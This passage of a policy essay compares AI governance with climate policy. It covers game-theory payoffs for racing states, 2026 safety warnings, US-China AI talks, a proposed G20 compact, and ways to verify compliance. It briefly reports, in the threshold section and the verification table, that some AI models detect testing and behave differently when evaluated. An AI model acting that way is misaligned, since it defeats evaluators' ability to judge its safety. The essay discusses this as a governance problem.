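Both states would do much better if they both held back, but each gains 1 by racing, whatever the other does. A state that holds back avoids 5 in expected harm but loses 6, a direct loss of 2 plus 4 relative to racing. This is a prisoners' dilemma, though the incentive to race is fairly small.

| What changes | Harm a state averts for itself | Cost plus rivalry gain | Result |
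|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 6 | Both race |
| The cost falls to 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | Both hold back |
| The expected loss doubles | 10 | 6 | Both hold back |
| A substitute costs 2 but causes no delay | 5 | 2 | Both hold back |
| The cost falls to 0, but the rivalry gain is 6 | 5 | 6 | Both race |

Making safety less burdensome helps in this example only because the rivalry gain is smaller than the harm a state would suffer itself. In the last row, safety imposes no burden and both states still race. A filter that runs on a finished model causes almost no delay, so a state would get little rivalry gain from skipping it, whereas a pause in training is entirely delay.

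Clearer evidence of harm could also matter more here than for the climate. In the earlier climate example, doubling the damage changed nothing because only a fiftieth of it fell at home. Here half the harm falls at home, so a state would hold back if it raised its estimate of its own loss from 5 to just over 6. Very little doubt would also be enough to push a cautious state back into the race.

The example assumes that each state's restraint does the same good whether or not the other state also holds back. Grace's thin ice analogy suggests instead that one reckless developer is enough to cause the whole catastrophe. Suppose that restraint averts the loss of 10 only if both states hold back. Each still gets 8 when both do, but a state that races alone now gets only 4, and one that holds back alone gets −6. Racing is now best only if the other state races, so this is a coordination game. A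 state will hold back if it thinks the other is at least 60 per cent likely to do so.

Mutual restraint is easier to achieve between two states that can reassure each other than among many developers, so it becomes harder if the technology spreads. If each developer is 90 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them do is 81 per cent with two developers but only 35 per cent with ten.

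### How clearly people can see the danger

The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, is AI's closest equivalent to the UN climate panel's reports. Yoshua Bengio led more than 100 experts in writing it. They described AI's use in cyberattacks as an existing problem, and noted that several companies had added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. But they reported that experts disagree widely about whether people might lose control of AI. Some think this is implausible, some think it's likely, and others think it's unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention.

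AI has advanced since February, and official warnings have become blunter. In late November the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes them as saying that nobody has a method for making a model act consistently as its developers intend, and that they saw "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that they found "significant limitations" in existing safety methods.

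That statement about missing evidence gives a government good reason to worry, but it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is. The table assesses AI in the same five ways as climate harm, again roughly.

| | Misuse by people | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harm exist? | Yes for cyberattacks; a serious fear for biological weapons | Small incidents so far |
| What causes it? | Clear in general, often hard to prove in one attack | Partly understood |
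| How large is it? | Disputed | Estimates run from negligible to human extinction |
| Who suffers? | Whomever the attacker chooses | Potentially everyone, including the developer |
| When does it strike? | Already under way | Unknown |

The risk of losing control of AI is about as hard to assess in 2026 as climate change was in 1990. It may be harder in one respect, because physicists in 1990 already had a well-tested account of how carbon dioxide traps heat. The victims are easier to identify, though. A rich country could hope that most climate damage would happen elsewhere, but nobody has identified a place that would be safe from an uncontrollable AI.

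#### Finding the threshold

Burnham has warned of a "tipping point" at which AI improves itself without human direction. Nobody can yet say which model, or how much automation, would cause it. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. This suggests that AI already does a good deal of AI research, but it doesn't show how much would be too much. Tests may also help less than hoped, because some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

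Cooperation collapsed in the poker-chip experiment when players didn't know the threshold, but there a buyer shared the benefit of each chip with nine other players. If the buyer had shared the same total benefit with only one other player, they would have got back a full euro, the price of an expensive chip. Nobody seems to have run that version, and it leaves out any rivalry gain. Still, it suggests that two states could cope with an uncertain threshold better than 200 can.

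#### Whether an accident would help

Many people expect governments to act only after an accident bad enough to frighten them but limited enough to survive. Chernobyl had roughly that effect on nuclear safety. An AI accident might show that a danger is real and who caused it. If it were traced to a particular developer, blame would be much easier to assign than it is for a flood. People would learn much less about how far developers can safely go, because they still wouldn't know how close the next accident would come to catastrophe.

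It may even be unclear whether AI caused the harm. In November 2026 somebody attacked the computers of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI, but investigators were still examining the attack when he called for international rules.

Visible harm can also make states race harder. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued in November that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. An accident in which a developer lost control of its own model might have a different effect, because a bigger lead would not protect against it.

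### Writers who compare AI with climate change

People who compare climate change with AI disagree about whether cooperation gets easier with time. In *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), the blogger act65 argues that it does for most problems of this kind. Overfishing, for example, begins as a prisoners' dilemma, but a ruined fishery is worth little to the fishermen who ruined it, and those who meet every season can punish cheats. Eventually cooperation becomes the best choice for everyone. The blogger expects climate change to follow the same course, but not artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A lead in AI doesn't shrink with use, the first to build AGI may win permanently, and rivals can't easily see each other's progress.

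This argument looks too hopeful about climate change. Three decades of growing damage have not turned the climate into a coordination game, and storms and heatwaves have done little to make governments act. The argument about AI assumes that the winner could control what it had built. act65 concedes this and calls it the strongest objection. If racing makes developers more likely to lose control, the prize may not be real, and convincing evidence of that could make cooperation the better choice.

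*Notes from the other existential risk* instead attributes the difference to the benefits that people would have to wait for. Christoph, who proposed tradable permits for computing, thinks the tools of climate policy would carry over fairly well. Some people with a background in climate policy mainly want AI governance to act before damage is undeniable, and cite the ozone treaty as a model. The dates support that reading, but it leaves out DuPont's substitutes and the trade ban.

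Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes an earlier round of AI talks in which Chinese officials seemed to treat AI somewhat as they had treated climate change, as one pillar of a stable relationship with Washington. American officials were more interested in security and in managing particular risks. If that is still true, AI talks could suffer whenever the wider relationship does.

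### Where talks between governments stand

The United States and China agreed in September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) largely matches the White House account, though only the Americans call the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two months later the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

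Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said in a speech that he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Afterwards, Trump said that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the phrase meant, and he promised not to allow strong regulation (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

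The most definite result from Shenzhen is an understanding, in Bessent's account, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xi and President Biden reached a narrower understanding in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement includes the two countries that matter most, but it has very little depth, in the language of climate treaties. Neither side gives up much, since few generals want a machine to run a war. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

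#### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it for a wider agreement. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of criminals' hands. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit.

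The guardrail on human control also requires AI to do "what we want", but the institute itself says nobody knows how to guarantee that. Read literally, the requirement would rule out the most advanced models, but governments are more likely to read it as a promise to try to make AI do what we want.

The G20 normally decides by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so the compact could easily come to resemble the Paris Agreement. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, points out that Britain needs both the United States and China to agree. If they did, the other members would add legitimacy but not much restraint. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Britain may have chosen that order because it fears free-riders or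 because it doesn't want to annoy its AI companies.

#### Checking that others comply

How well a state could verify compliance with an AI agreement depends on what the agreement covers. Inspectors can count missiles, and a nuclear test can be detected from the shaking of the ground, but a change to a computer program leaves no such trace.

| Promise | How another state might check it | Main gap |
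|---|---|---|
| Humans take part in major military decisions | Hardly at all | Soldiers could switch the safeguard off in minutes |
| Each side reports serious incidents | By comparing reports with leaks and visible damage | No agreed definition of an incident |
| Companies test models before release | Through outside evaluators inside the companies | Secret models, and models that behave differently in tests |
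| Training runs stay below a size limit | By tracking chips, data centres and electricity use | Better training methods, and computing rented abroad |

Computing is the most promising thing to monitor, because the largest training runs need huge buildings full of specialised chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed how to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and the developer would have to show inspectors that the training it had declared could have produced that copy. Inspectors would also track who bought the chips, so that nobody could build up a secret stock. This would require cooperation from chipmakers and considerable access to rival companies' data centres, which neither government has offered.

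Checks don't need to be perfect to make an agreement worth keeping. In the two-state example, suppose the states face the same choice repeatedly and each period matters half as much as the one before. A state that cheats gets 9 instead of 8 each period until its rival notices, after which both race and get nothing. The cheating state ends up worse off if its rival notices within three periods, but better off if detection takes four. This assumes that the cheating state can still lose what it has gained. If a few months' lead were enough to win outright, discovering the cheating afterwards would not undo the win.
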